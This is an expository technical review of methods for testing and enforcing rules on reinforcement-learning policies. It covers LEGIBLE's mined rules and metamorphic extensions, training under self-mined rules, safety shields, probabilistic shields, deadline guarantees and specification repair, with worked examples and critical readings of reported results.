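LEGIBLE is designed for agents trained by Q-learning. Such an agent learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on. In each state, the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value and rates the one with the lowest Q-value worst.

A state is a list of features, such as whether the way north is free or how far away a ghost is. LEGIBLE divides numerical features into ten intervals, so a rule can refer to a range of values. Positive rules name an action to take, and negative rules name one to avoid.

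To find the rules, Tappler and colleagues run the policy for 600 episodes and record every state with the action the agent chose. They set up two classification problems for each action. For north, for example, the positive rules must separate the states where the agent went north from those where it did something else, and the negative rules must separate the states where north had the lowest Q-value from those where the agent went north.

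An algorithm called RIPPER solves these problems by building each rule one condition at a time and then removing conditions that fit only the training data. It normally picks the condition with the highest information gain:

gain = p₁ · [log₂(p₁/(p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀/(p₀ + n₀))]

Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of wanted and unwanted examples that the rule covers before the new condition is added, and p₁ and n₁ are the numbers afterwards. Suppose the rule "avoid north" has no conditions yet and covers 200 wanted and 800 unwanted examples. Adding "if there is a wall to the north" leaves 150 wanted and 10 unwanted examples, for a gain of about 334. Adding "if the nearest pellet is not to the north" leaves 180 wanted and 420 unwanted examples, for a gain of about 105. RIPPER would add the wall condition because its gain is higher.

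LEGIBLE multiplies this gain by a measure of how much the feature matters to the policy. The measure comes from LIME, a tool that makes many small changes to a state, records how the policy responds, and fits a simple model to the responses. The weights of that model show which features influenced the choice. This favours conditions that the policy depends on over conditions that only tend to accompany an action. Finally, Tappler and colleagues discard every rule that has an accuracy below 0.9 on separate data or covers fewer than 1% of cases.

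Mined rules can help explain an agent's behaviour even if nobody enforces them. Tappler and colleagues noticed that Pac-Man agents trained with PPO, another common learning algorithm, chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into dangerous ones. On the small level, rules mined from PPO and Q-learning agents mentioned ghosts about equally often, but 60% of the rules from Q-learning agents referred to whether a ghost was scared, and therefore harmless, compared with 21% of the rules from PPO agents. The PPO agents seem not to have distinguished well enough between harmless and dangerous ghosts. Tappler and colleagues add that enforcing rules does not work well for algorithms like PPO, so the mining step suits more algorithms than the rest of the method does.

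### Extending a rule to similar situations

An agent may learn to avoid walls to the north but still walk into walls to the east. LEGIBLE looks for such gaps with metamorphic relations, which come from software testing and state how a program's output should change when its input changes. For example, if a program returns 120 for the factorial of 5, it should return 6 × 120 = 720 for the factorial of 6. A tester can check this without knowing either correct answer, but passing does not prove the program correct, since a program that always returns 0 would also pass.

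For a policy, the input is the state and the output is the action. Tappler and colleagues build their relations from smaller parts called feature relations, written

⟨a, a′, i, j, R⟩.

This links action a in one state to action a′ in another if feature i of the first state and feature j of the second satisfy the relation R. For the wall rule, the feature relation is

⟨north, east, way north free, way east free, =⟩.

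The mined rule is "avoid north if the way north is not free". The relation replaces north with east in both the action and the condition, and its equals sign leaves the value "not free" unchanged, which gives "avoid east if the way east is not free".

A full metamorphic relation for a quarter turn has to rotate every direction in the state, including those of walls, pellets, capsules and ghosts. Tappler and colleagues drop conditions on exact coordinates because these carry little information. They apply the relation repeatedly until it produces no new rules, which happens after three turns. The table shows the results for the two mined rules mentioned earlier:

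| Turn | Negative rule | Positive rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Avoid north if there is a wall to the north | Go north if the nearest pellet is north, the second ghost is west, and there is no wall north or west |
| 90° | Avoid east if there is a wall to the east | Go east if the pellet is east, the ghost is north, and there is no wall east or north |
| 180° | Avoid south if there is a wall to the south | Go south if the pellet is south, the ghost is east, and there is no wall south or east |
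| 270° | Avoid west if there is a wall to the west | Go west if the pellet is west, the ghost is south, and there is no wall west or south |

In the driving tasks, the relations extend a rule about one nearby vehicle to the other vehicles the agent observes. They also turn rules for changing to the left lane into rules for changing to the right lane, and vice versa.

Someone who knows the environment has to write these relations by hand, and a relation can be wrong. For example, if the law allows overtaking only on the left, a rule for overtaking on the left should not be turned into one for overtaking on the right. LEGIBLE's later test rejects the rules produced by a false symmetry when that symmetry lowers the return, but they may pass if the reward ignores the overtaking law.

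Tappler and colleagues describe LEGIBLE as the first use of metamorphic testing in reinforcement learning, but *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing policies, cites three earlier uses from 2022 and 2023. LEGIBLE enforces the extended rules and measures how the return changes, whereas ordinary metamorphic testing would fail a policy merely for treating two symmetrical situations differently.

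### Enforcing the rules

While the policy runs, a program checks at every step which rules apply to the current state. If the positive rules that apply all prescribe the same action, the agent takes it. If no positive rule applies, or if positive rules prescribe different actions, the program sets the Q-value of every action that a negative rule forbids to minus infinity, and the agent takes the action with the highest remaining Q-value. If the negative rules forbid every action, the agent picks one at random.

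Suppose the Q-values in some state are 12 for north, 10 for east, 8 for south, 5 for west and 3 for staying put:

| Rules that apply | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | North | It has the highest Q-value. |
| Avoid north | East | It has the highest Q-value among the allowed actions. |
| Go south | South | Only one action is prescribed. |
| Go south; avoid south | South | A single prescribed action overrides negative rules. |
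| Go south; go west | North | The positive rules conflict, so the program ignores both. |
| Go south; go west; avoid north | East | The negative rule still applies. |

Positive and negative rules can appear together only when the program combines rules from different sources, because extending a rule never changes it from positive to negative. A shield also blocks actions, but it usually enforces a designer's requirements, such as safety.

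To look for weaknesses, Tappler and colleagues run the policy first without rules and then once for each mined rule, enforcing that rule together with its extensions. Each run has 250 episodes in Pac-Man and 100 in the driving tasks. If enforcing a rule significantly raises the average return over the run without rules (Welch test, p < 0.05), they count this as a weakness in the policy.

In one small Pac-Man level, the useful rule was "avoid north if there is a wall to the north and no pellet there", together with its three rotations. Walking into a wall wastes a step and loses one point. The policies had learned narrower versions of such rules for other directions. In a larger level, for example, the mined rule against going south also required several other conditions, such as the nearest pellet being to the east. The extended rule removes these unnecessary conditions and shows the user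 what the policy failed to learn.

### How often LEGIBLE finds weaknesses

Tappler and colleagues tested six Pac-Man levels, which differ in size and in whether they contain capsules that make ghosts harmless, and five driving tasks. They trained five policies for each, 55 in total, and compared LEGIBLE with two random methods. "Random changes" blocks or forces random actions in about 3% of states. "Random rules" uses rules with the same typical lengths and feature values as the mined ones, but without metamorphic relations. The table shows the share of tests that found a weakness:

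| Environment | Random changes | Random rules | LEGIBLE | LEGIBLE tests per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 1% | 13% | 105.4 |
| Small, no capsules | 1% | 3% | 11% | 85.0 |
| Medium | 1% | 4% | 8% | 117.6 |
| Medium, no capsules | 1% | 0% | 9% | 109.6 |
| Original | 0% | 0% | 16% | 121.6 |
| Original, no capsules | 2% | 3% | 14% | 108.8 |
| Highway | 2% | 14% | 5% | 90.8 |
| Highway-fast | 7% | 20% | 12% | 119.6 |
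| Merge | 9% | 24% | 16% | 109.6 |
| Intersection | 6% | 0% | 12% | 20.8 |
| Roundabout | 1% | 6% | 11% | 33.6 |

LEGIBLE's rates range from 5% to 16%. The paper's text gives 5% to 24%, but in its tables 24% is the rate for random rules in the merge task.

The Pac-Man results support the method best. Random rules rarely helped there, so the advantage of LEGIBLE probably comes from extending real rules through real symmetries. In highway, highway-fast and merge, random rules found more weaknesses than LEGIBLE. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may fit these tasks poorly, or that the policies generalise well but have other faults that random rules expose. A rise in return does not prove that the policy failed to apply a symmetry, because random rules can also raise the return. The driving policies may also have been easy to improve because they had not finished learning. Further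 training raised their returns but made little difference in Pac-Man.

### Combining rules into a better policy

Each test covers one mined rule and its extensions. To build an improved policy, Tappler and colleagues combine the rule sets that revealed weaknesses, using a greedy search:

1. Start with no rules, and record the average return of the original policy as the best so far.
2. Add the next rule set that revealed a weakness, and run the policy with all the rules collected up to that point.
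3. Keep the new rule set if the average return beats the best so far, and otherwise drop it.
4. Continue until every such rule set has had one turn.

Suppose the original return is 1,000. Rule set A raises it to 1,080, so the search keeps A. Adding B lowers it to 1,060, so the search drops B. Adding C to A raises it to 1,150, and the search ends with A and C. B and C without A might have done better, but the search never tests that pair. Testing every combination of 14 rule sets would take 2¹⁴ = 16,384 runs, compared with 14 for the greedy search.

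The final policies combined 2.0 to 5.4 rule sets on average. The table compares their returns with those of the original policies and of policies trained for twice as long. The last column, calculated from the reported averages, shows the change in return from the original policy.

| Environment | Original policy | Doubled training | With rules | Change with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,023.6 | 1,018.4 | 1,268.9 | +24% |
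| Small, no capsules | 450.6 | 447.9 | 635.7 | +41% |
| Medium | 1,339.6 | 1,371.4 | 1,601.1 | +20% |
| Medium, no capsules | 840.9 | 789.4 | 1,050.2 | +25% |
| Original | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 | +27% |
| Original, no capsules | 784.8 | 796.4 | 1,194.8 | +52% |
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 | +165% |
| Highway-fast | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 | +303% |
| Merge | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 | +21% |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 | +10% |
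| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 | +115% |

The rules outperformed doubled training in every environment. For highway-fast, the paper's text gives a 274% improvement, while its tables imply 303%. Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci (2026), in *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, later describe the driving result as a roughly fourfold increase, which agrees with the tables. The difference of 1.2 in the intersection environment could easily be due to chance, since the standard errors are 0.7 for the original policy and 0.5 with rules.

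Finding the rules also requires running many episodes in the environment. On the small Pac-Man level, about 105 tests of 250 episodes each take roughly 26,000 episodes per policy. If an episode lasts 100 steps, that is 2.6 million steps, about as many as the 2.5 million used to train the policy. LEGIBLE therefore adds many environment steps after training, and a policy trained for twice as long is a reasonable comparison.

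### Useful knowledge and independent duties

The wall rule helps the agent do its original task better because walking into walls wastes time, which the reward already penalises. But following many of the other rules that users care about can reduce the agent's reward.

Suppose users object to Pac-Man eating ghosts. Each harmless ghost is worth 200 points, so a rule against eating them would probably lower the return, and LEGIBLE would reject it. The mining step would be unlikely to propose such a rule anyway, because mined rules describe what the agent already does, and an agent that has learned to chase harmless ghosts provides no examples of leaving them alone.

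The opposite error is also possible. If a driving reward favours speed and doesn't account for school zones, LEGIBLE could accept a rule that makes the car accelerate near a school. The highway-fast return rose from 48.1 to 193.8, but Tappler and colleagues do not report separate violation rates, so it is unclear whether the improved policy satisfies any particular specification more often. A tester would have to measure how often the policy satisfies the specification before and after adding the rules. That probability could rise if the rules prevent collisions already penalised in the reward, or fall if they encourage violations that the reward doesn't cover.

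### Repeated tests and selection by score

With a significance threshold of 0.05, a rule set that had no real effect would still show a significant rise about 5% of the time if the test covers only rises, or about 2.5% of the time if it covers differences in either direction. With 100 such rule sets per policy, we would expect between two and five false weaknesses. Tappler and colleagues found weaknesses in every policy, but with so many tests this would be likely even if the policies had none.

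The detection rates are therefore more informative. LEGIBLE's 5% in the highway task is close to what chance could produce, while its 8% to 16% in Pac-Man is higher. The tests for a policy also share one run without rules, so if that run happens to have an unusually low return, many rule sets will look better than they are.

Choosing rules by their return creates another bias, because the search tends to keep rule sets that scored well partly by luck. If 14 rule sets are equally good and each measured average has a standard error of 20 points, the highest average will overstate the true return by about 34 points. This is too small to explain the gain of 245 points on the small Pac-Man level, but a similar effect could matter in the intersection task. Measuring the final returns on new episodes after choosing the rules would remove this bias, but Tappler and colleagues do not state whether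 they did so.

A follow-up study, *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter test and extends the method to continuous actions, such as how much force a robot's motor applies. Its program divides the state space into regions and describes the policy in each region with linear formulas. For example, a region for a simulated swimming robot might contain all states where 0.7 times the angle of its second joint, plus some other terms, exceeds 0.4. The program mirrors this region by changing 0.7 to −0.7, enforces the original region's motor formulas there, and checks whether the return rises.

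Lopez-Miguel and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each set of mirrored rules and 1,500 for the original policy. They compared each set with the original policy using a version of Dunnett's test, which limits the chance of any false positive among the 25 rule sets in a batch to about 5%. In a simulated Moon-landing task, they found improvements in 67% to 100% of runs, depending on how they mirrored the rules, and the largest gain was 8.2%. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, they found improvements in 22% to 33% of runs, with gains of up to 18%. They found no improvements in two simple tasks where the policy was already optimal.

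This is better evidence that mirrored rules can expose real weaknesses, although the gains are much smaller than the largest ones in the driving tasks. The correction for repeated tests is also incomplete, because the program tries a more detailed set of regions and tests again whenever a batch shows no improvement. With five independent batches, the chance of at least one false alarm could rise to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The nine runs per task come from only three trained policies, so an improvement in a third of the runs could reflect a weakness in just one policy.

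### Training an agent under its own rules

LEGIBLE enforces rules on a finished policy and rejects those that don't help. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) enforced an agent's own rules during training, without first testing whether they helped. The main task was CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps and earns one point per step.

Liu divided each of the four state measurements into four ranges, which gives 4⁴ = 256 cells. A program recorded which action the agent took in each cell. If the agent took one action often enough in a cell, the program made that action a rule and blocked the alternative whenever the agent returned to that cell.

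In a pilot with two networks, a rule needed the same action at least 90% of the time. One network's return fell from 500 to 121.3, while the other's rose from 131.0 to 162.5. The rules covered only 0.41% and 6.98% of the test steps. Liu then lowered the threshold to 70% and trained eight networks. The table shows their average returns over 20 test episodes, including how the networks trained under rules did once Liu switched the rules off:

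| Network | Trained without rules | Trained with rules, rules on | Trained with rules, rules off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500.0 | 182.3 | 127.8 |
| 2 | 131.0 | 293.5 | 365.1 |
| 3 | 153.8 | 500.0 | 217.9 |
| 4 | 130.2 | 387.2 | 237.6 |
| 5 | 201.3 | 149.2 | 80.0 |
| 6 | 500.0 | 96.1 | 486.4 |
| 7 | 500.0 | 403.2 | 120.8 |
| 8 | 500.0 | 161.2 | 165.4 |
| Average | 327.0 | 271.6 | 225.1 |

With the rules on, three networks did better than their counterparts trained without rules, and five did worse. Scores fell by 55 points on average, but the changes varied so much that the standard error is about 100, so the experiment does not show that the rules are harmful on average. All four networks that had scored 500 did worse, but 500 is the maximum score, so they could not have improved. The clearest evidence that a rule can be harmful is network 6, which scored 486.4 on its own and only 96.1 when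 the rules overrode it.

One problem Liu identifies with this kind of training is that the rules generate their own supporting evidence. Once a rule forces the agent to push left in some cell, every new record from that cell shows a push to the left, and the program counts it as further evidence for the rule. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from actions that the rules had forced. Across all eight networks, the program never withdrew a rule or changed the action a rule forced.

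The other problem is that the network learns nothing from a forced action. The learning algorithm, REINFORCE, adjusts the network using the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action. If a rule leaves only one action, its probability is 1 and the logarithm is 0, whatever the network's weights are. Rules forced the action in between 37% and 74% of training steps.

LEGIBLE avoids both problems because it mines rules only after training and then tests them against the unguided policy. Liu's results therefore don't contradict it, but they show that a rule that accurately describes an agent's behaviour can still be a bad rule to enforce.

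Another of Liu's experiments shows that the source of the rules matters. In Acrobot, an agent must swing up a two-part arm, and the worst possible return is −500. Liu combined the rules of eight networks into one policy, and in 89% of its decisions the rules disagreed about the action. Following the most consistent rule gave a return of −443.4, while choosing among the applicable rules at random gave −187.0. The rules came from the varied actions that the networks tried during training, but in testing each network always took its most probable action. When Liu rebuilt the rules from the most probable actions, following the most consistent rule gave −141.8 and choosing at random gave −234.3.

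### Similar rules, different behaviour

Two agents with similar rules may still behave differently. Liu compared the rules of two CartPole networks using the Jaccard index, the number of shared rules divided by the number of distinct rules across both sets, and got 0.58. The sets had 77 cells in common and prescribed the same action in all of them. Yet on 10,000 new states, the two networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about what chance would produce with two possible actions.

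Half of the test states came from episodes of one network and half from episodes of the other. Each network used both directions about equally in states it had visited itself, but almost always pushed in one direction in states the other had visited. The cells may also be too large, since two networks can have the same usual action in a cell and still choose different actions in many of its states.

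LEGIBLE's accuracy requirement of 0.9 applies to states like those the policy visited during data collection, so a rule may be less accurate in states the policy rarely reaches. To know whether two policies behave alike, a user has to compare their actions directly.

Liu's evidence is limited to two simple control tasks with eight networks each. The comparison of behaviour covers only one pair of networks, and Liu chose the 70% threshold after the stricter one had failed. In Acrobot, every network scored −500 with or without rules, so training under them made no measurable difference.

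## How can rules be enforced while the agent acts?

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a broken rule. LEGIBLE also blocks actions, but it checks only the current state. A shield has to look ahead, because an action can make a violation unavoidable several steps before it occurs. Looking ahead requires some model of the environment, so the shield's guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

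### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into reinforcement learning, adapting a 2015 proposal by Bloem and others for enforcing rules on running systems. Their construction has four steps:

1. Turn the rule into a monitor. The rule has to be a safety rule, so that every violation shows up at some definite step.
2. Combine the monitor with a model of the environment. The model lists what can happen after each action but needs no probabilities. It can be coarse, provided it leaves out nothing that can really happen.
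3. Compute the winning region, which contains the combined states from which the agent can keep the rule whatever the environment does. The program starts with every state in which the rule is unbroken, removes each state where every action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until it finds nothing more to remove.
4. While the agent acts, allow an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

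One of their test rules forbids a robot from spending more than two consecutive steps on bombs. Suppose a corridor has five cells, A to E, with bombs on B, C and D and the goal at E. The robot starts at A and can move left, move right or stay. A detour without bombs from A to E takes eight moves instead of four. The monitor counts consecutive steps on bombs and reports a violation when the count reaches three.

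At C with a count of 2, the robot has not yet broken the rule, but whatever it does next, it will spend a third step on a bomb. The program therefore removes this state from the set. It removes no other, since a robot at B or D with a count of 2 can still step off. The table shows what the shield allows:

| Cell and count | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0 | wall | allowed | allowed |
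| B, 1 | allowed | allowed | blocked, leads to C with count 2 |
| B, 2 | allowed | blocked, breaks the rule | blocked, breaks the rule |

The robot may step onto B and come back, but it can't cross the corridor. If each move subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 10, the direct route has a return of 6 and the detour has a return of 2, so the rule lowers the robot's return by 4 points.

In another example from Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and the agent must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could then fill the tank. This limit follows from the rule and the model of the tank, so nobody had to write it into the rule.

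### Shielding during training or only afterwards

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one.

A post-posed shield works on a finished policy, even one trained without it. If engineers add the shield only at deployment, exploration during training is unrestricted, and the agent may break the rule many times while it learns, which may be acceptable in a simulator. The return can be lower after deployment, though, because the policy never learned how to act when the shield overrides it. In the corridor, a policy trained without a shield would head straight for E. At B, the shield would block the next move and might send the robot back to A, where the policy would step onto B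 again. The robot would then repeat this loop, obeying the rule but never reaching the goal.

An agent trained with the shield active can learn to take the detour. It also has fewer actions to explore and, if the model is correct, avoids violations during training. Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning algorithms that converge on ordinary Markov decision processes still converge with a shield if the agent observes the shield's state and the shield picks replacement actions with fixed probabilities.

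In their experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. A simulated car trained without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the submarine video game Seaquest, the shield did not affect performance. Part of the advantage in the other tasks comes from how they set up the comparison. In the grid and car tasks, the reported reward includes penalties for violations, so a shield raises the score just by preventing them. The shielded grid agents could also update their estimates for several actions after one step. On one grid, only a shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected choices found the best path, so results also depend on how the shield handles rejected actions.

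### Why the shield has to stay on

Removing the shield after training can let the agent take forbidden actions. A post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one after the agent proposes it, and the agent may credit the safe action's reward to its own proposal. It can then learn that the unsafe action is a good choice, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing it. Penalising rejected proposals helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

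With a preemptive shield, the agent never tries the blocked actions, so it learns nothing about them. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with all its values at 0 and loses a point at every step. After training, its best allowed action might have a value of −3, while a blocked action is still at 0. If the shield were then removed, the agent would choose the blocked action. Liu found that the network learns nothing from a forced action, which suggests that agents that adjust action probabilities directly have the same problem.

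Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a post-posed shield must remain active after training. They base this on how the agent learns and do not measure how often a policy breaks the rules once the shield is removed. A designer who wants a policy that follows the rules without a shield has to train for that separately, for example by training the agent on a safety controller's corrections.

### When some risk is acceptable

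Suppose the corridor is slippery and each move fails 1% of the time, leaving the robot where it is. A robot that steps onto B and tries to leave breaks the rule only if two moves in a row fail, which has a probability of 0.01² = 0.0001. But the construction depends only on whether a violation is possible, not on how likely it is, so the shield blocks the robot from stepping onto B. The robot could therefore never collect a coin placed there.

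Probabilistic shields tolerate some risk. One common kind blocks an action if its risk exceeds a set multiple of the lowest achievable risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that such local checks don't guarantee that the total risk stays within a limit. Suppose an agent makes two decisions in a row, each with a cautious option that fails 3% of the time and a bold one that fails 6% of the time. A shield that allows up to twice the lowest achievable risk permits the bold option both times. If the agent takes it both times, the total risk is 1 − 0.94² = 11.6%. This exceeds a limit of 10%, which the agent could have met by choosing the cautious option twice, for a total risk of 5.9%.

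Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both keep the probability of disaster within a set limit and leave unchanged every policy that already meets the limit. Suppose the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and an action that always leads to disaster, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. When the agent is in one room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. It must therefore either change an acceptable policy or allow the unacceptable one.

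One response is to assume the worst about the paths the shield can't observe. This guarantees that the limit is kept, but in experiments such shields permitted the same actions as classical ones. Assuming the best permits nearly every action but loses the guarantee. Heck and colleagues therefore also build shields that allow only some of the acceptable policies, for example by allowing the risk only in the first room. These shields keep the limit and become more permissive as they process more recorded behaviour, though they can need a lot of it.

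All these shields start from a known model. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) instead let the agent estimate its own movements as it learns. The agent sees the labels of nearby states, estimates the chance of entering an unsafe one within a few steps, and avoids actions whose estimated risk is too high. It considers more actions as it gains experience. On a slippery grid, this method cut the share of training episodes ending in an unsafe state from 36.48% to 0%, and the number of episodes needed to converge from 500 to 170. In a Pac-Man game, the share of unsafe endings fell from 52.69% to 10.77%, but the agent took longer routes to win. The remaining failures show the limits of an estimated model. For the grid, Hasanbeig and colleagues took the true slipperiness into account when they picked the risk threshold, and they recommend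 a more cautious setting when it is unknown.

### Keeping a deadline with a chosen probability

Some rules require the agent to finish something by a deadline. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) presents a method that lets the user choose a minimum probability of keeping such a rule in each training episode, including the first. The agent is a simulated drone on an 8 × 8 grid that must collect a package, deliver it to one of two places and return to base, with about 20 steps for each stage. It earns reward for flying over certain cells, which is unrelated to the delivery.

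The drone's state consists of its position, the monitor's state and the time. Using the method requires knowing which moves are possible and which of them happen with probability at least 1 − ε, but not the exact transition probabilities. The method also assumes that a failed move puts the drone at most one step further from completing the task.

Let d be the number of successful moves the drone still needs and k the number of steps left. A failed move wastes one step and may require another to undo it, so the drone can afford at least ⌊(k − d)/2⌋ failures, where the brackets mean rounding down. If it heads straight for completion, its chance of finishing in time is at least

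Σ [k! / (i!(k − i)!)] · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to ⌊(k − d)/2⌋.

Before training, a program checks every action in every state. It assumes the action has its worst possible outcome, then computes a lower bound on the probability of finishing the task in the steps that remain. If the bound is below the user's threshold, the program removes the action. When no actions are left, the drone must move toward completing the task. For example, suppose the worst outcome of a sightseeing move leaves the drone six moves from finishing with ten steps to go, so it can still finish if at most two moves fail. With a threshold of 0.7, the program keeps the sightseeing move if each move fails with probability ε = 0.1, which gives a bound of 0.93, and removes it if ε = 0.2, which gives a bound of 0.68.

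In the simulation, moves actually failed 10% of the time. The table shows how often the drone kept the rule during training and its average reward over the last 5,000 episodes:

| Assumed ε | Threshold | Rule kept | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 54.1% | 205.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 69.0% | 195.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.7 | 83.9% | 193.9 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 75.8% | 175.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 90.2% | 176.7 |
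| 0.15 | 0.7 | 95.5% | 155.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 93.6% | 141.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 98.1% | 144.1 |
| 0.20 | 0.7 | 99.0% | 130.6 |

The drone met the threshold in every setting. With the assumed failure rate, ε, correctly set to 0.1, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the reward by about 6%. At a threshold of 0.7, overestimating ε as 0.2 lowered the reward by about a third, though the drone also kept the rule more often. With ε at 0.15 or 0.2, the reward rose slightly between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6, although Aksaray and colleagues write that a higher threshold lowers the reward.

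For comparison, an agent trained with ordinary Q-learning earned reward only for completing the delivery. It eventually learned to do so, but succeeded in only 35.8% of its training episodes because it had to discover the task by trial and error.

### Deadlines for moving robots

The method used for the drone lists every state, which is impossible when positions are continuous. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) enforces signal temporal logic rules throughout training by tracking how much time the agent has to spare. The rules can involve moving targets, such as a charging station on a vehicle.

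For a single target, the margin is the time left minus the longest time the trip could take. Suppose a charger is 30 metres away and the robot has 40 seconds to reach it. The robot can move at 2 metres per second, disturbances can slow it by up to 0.5 metres per second, and the charger can drive away at up to 0.5 metres per second. In the worst case, the robot has to cover 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 metres at 1.5 metres per second, which takes 33.3 seconds and leaves a margin of 6.7 seconds. If it is still 30 metres away ten seconds later, the margin is zero, and it has to head for the charger at full speed.

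At each step, the learning agent proposes a velocity. Solving a small optimisation problem then gives the smallest correction that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast, and the robot moves with the corrected velocity. When a rule names several targets, the program first puts them in a feasible order and uses the smallest margin in the sequence.

The method assumes that the robot controls its velocity directly, so a car with a limited turning circle would need a different calculation. It also needs the targets' current positions and velocities, and limits on their speeds and on the disturbance. Each episode must start from a state where the robot can meet all its deadlines.

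Yüksel and colleagues tested two rules in simulated episodes of 300 steps, with ten training runs each. The first required the agent to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and the agent followed it 99.56% of the time during training. The second combined visits to a charger with timed stays at two randomly moving targets, and the agent followed it 95.2% of the time. Both agents earned less reward than an unconstrained one. The agent with the second rule earned the least because it spent more of each episode away from its main task.

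In most failures, the robot arrived late. When it can't move fast enough to preserve the margin, the optimiser relaxes the requirement by an amount called slack. A theorem limits the delay in proportion to the slack, but the slack has no limit, so the theorem doesn't give a maximum delay in advance. The corrections also have to stay on after training, because the reward has no term for charging and so doesn't teach the policy to visit a charger.

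### When the shield's assumptions are false

If the real environment does something the model rules out, the shield's guarantee no longer applies. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield then allows every action, because the game counts as won once the environment departs from the model. A shield can therefore stop protecting the agent in unusual conditions.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, repair the specification when this happens. GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", is a restricted form of temporal logic for runs without an end. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the agent meets these guarantees". Each side can contain conditions on the starting state, conditions on every step, and goals to reach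 again and again:

(startₑ ∧ □stepₑ ∧ □◇goalₑ) → (startₐ ∧ □stepₐ ∧ □◇goalₐ)

Here e stands for the environment and a for the agent, and either side can have several recurring goals. A shield can be computed in polynomial time for the restricted form, while full linear temporal logic can take doubly exponential time. The shield also blocks actions that would make the recurring goals impossible to achieve, though it doesn't force the agent to pursue them.

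Their first example is a pump in a mine. One guarantee says that if the water is high, the pump runs at the next step. Another says that if there is methane, the pump is off at the next step, since running it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the guarantees contradict each other. The repair then proceeds as follows:

1. A checker notices the violated assumption and pauses the agent. The record of events up to that point is the violating trace.
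2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit the trace. In the mine, it drops the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
3. A second program checks whether an agent could still meet all the guarantees. If so, the repair ends with a new shield and unchanged guarantees.
4. If not, the second program produces a strategy by which the environment could force a violation. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, and repeats this until an agent can meet them. In the mine, the first guarantee becomes "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump runs at the next step".

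The checker can't detect every false assumption. To guarantee that high water always clears eventually, Georgescu and colleagues have to assume that methane-free periods keep recurring. No finite trace can disprove that assumption, so the checker can only warn that no such period has occurred for a long time.

They trained agents while the original assumptions held and then tested them in an environment that violated one. The table shows the mine results, where rewards are negative because they consist of costs for energy, switching and high water:

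| Controller | Average reward in the test | Episodes keeping the repaired guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learned policy, original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learned policy, shield repaired during the run | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |

The original shield in this comparison allows the agent's action whenever the guarantees conflict. With the repaired shield, the agent scored about 18 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance given the standard errors of 7 and 10. It kept the repaired guarantees but scored about 93 points lower than with no shield. The fixed controller also kept them, but it couldn't plan around energy prices and did much worse.

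In Seaquest, repair raised the reward. Georgescu and colleagues built the original shield on the assumption that the submarine loses one unit of oxygen per step. In the test, the loss doubled once the oxygen fell to 48 units. Agents with the original shield ran out of oxygen in every episode and scored 0 on average. With repair during the run, they never ran out and scored 58.8, compared with 224.6 in training. The paper's repair trace shows that the program weakened the specification by dropping the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels.

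### Does repair change what was promised?

Weakening a guarantee changes the standard for judging the agent. The 100% figure for the mine measures compliance with the repaired guarantees, and the agent still breaks one of the original two whenever high water and methane occur together. In Seaquest, success means only that the submarine never ran out of oxygen, so the figure would be the same if it rescued no divers. Either figure could mislead an operator who relied on the original guarantees.

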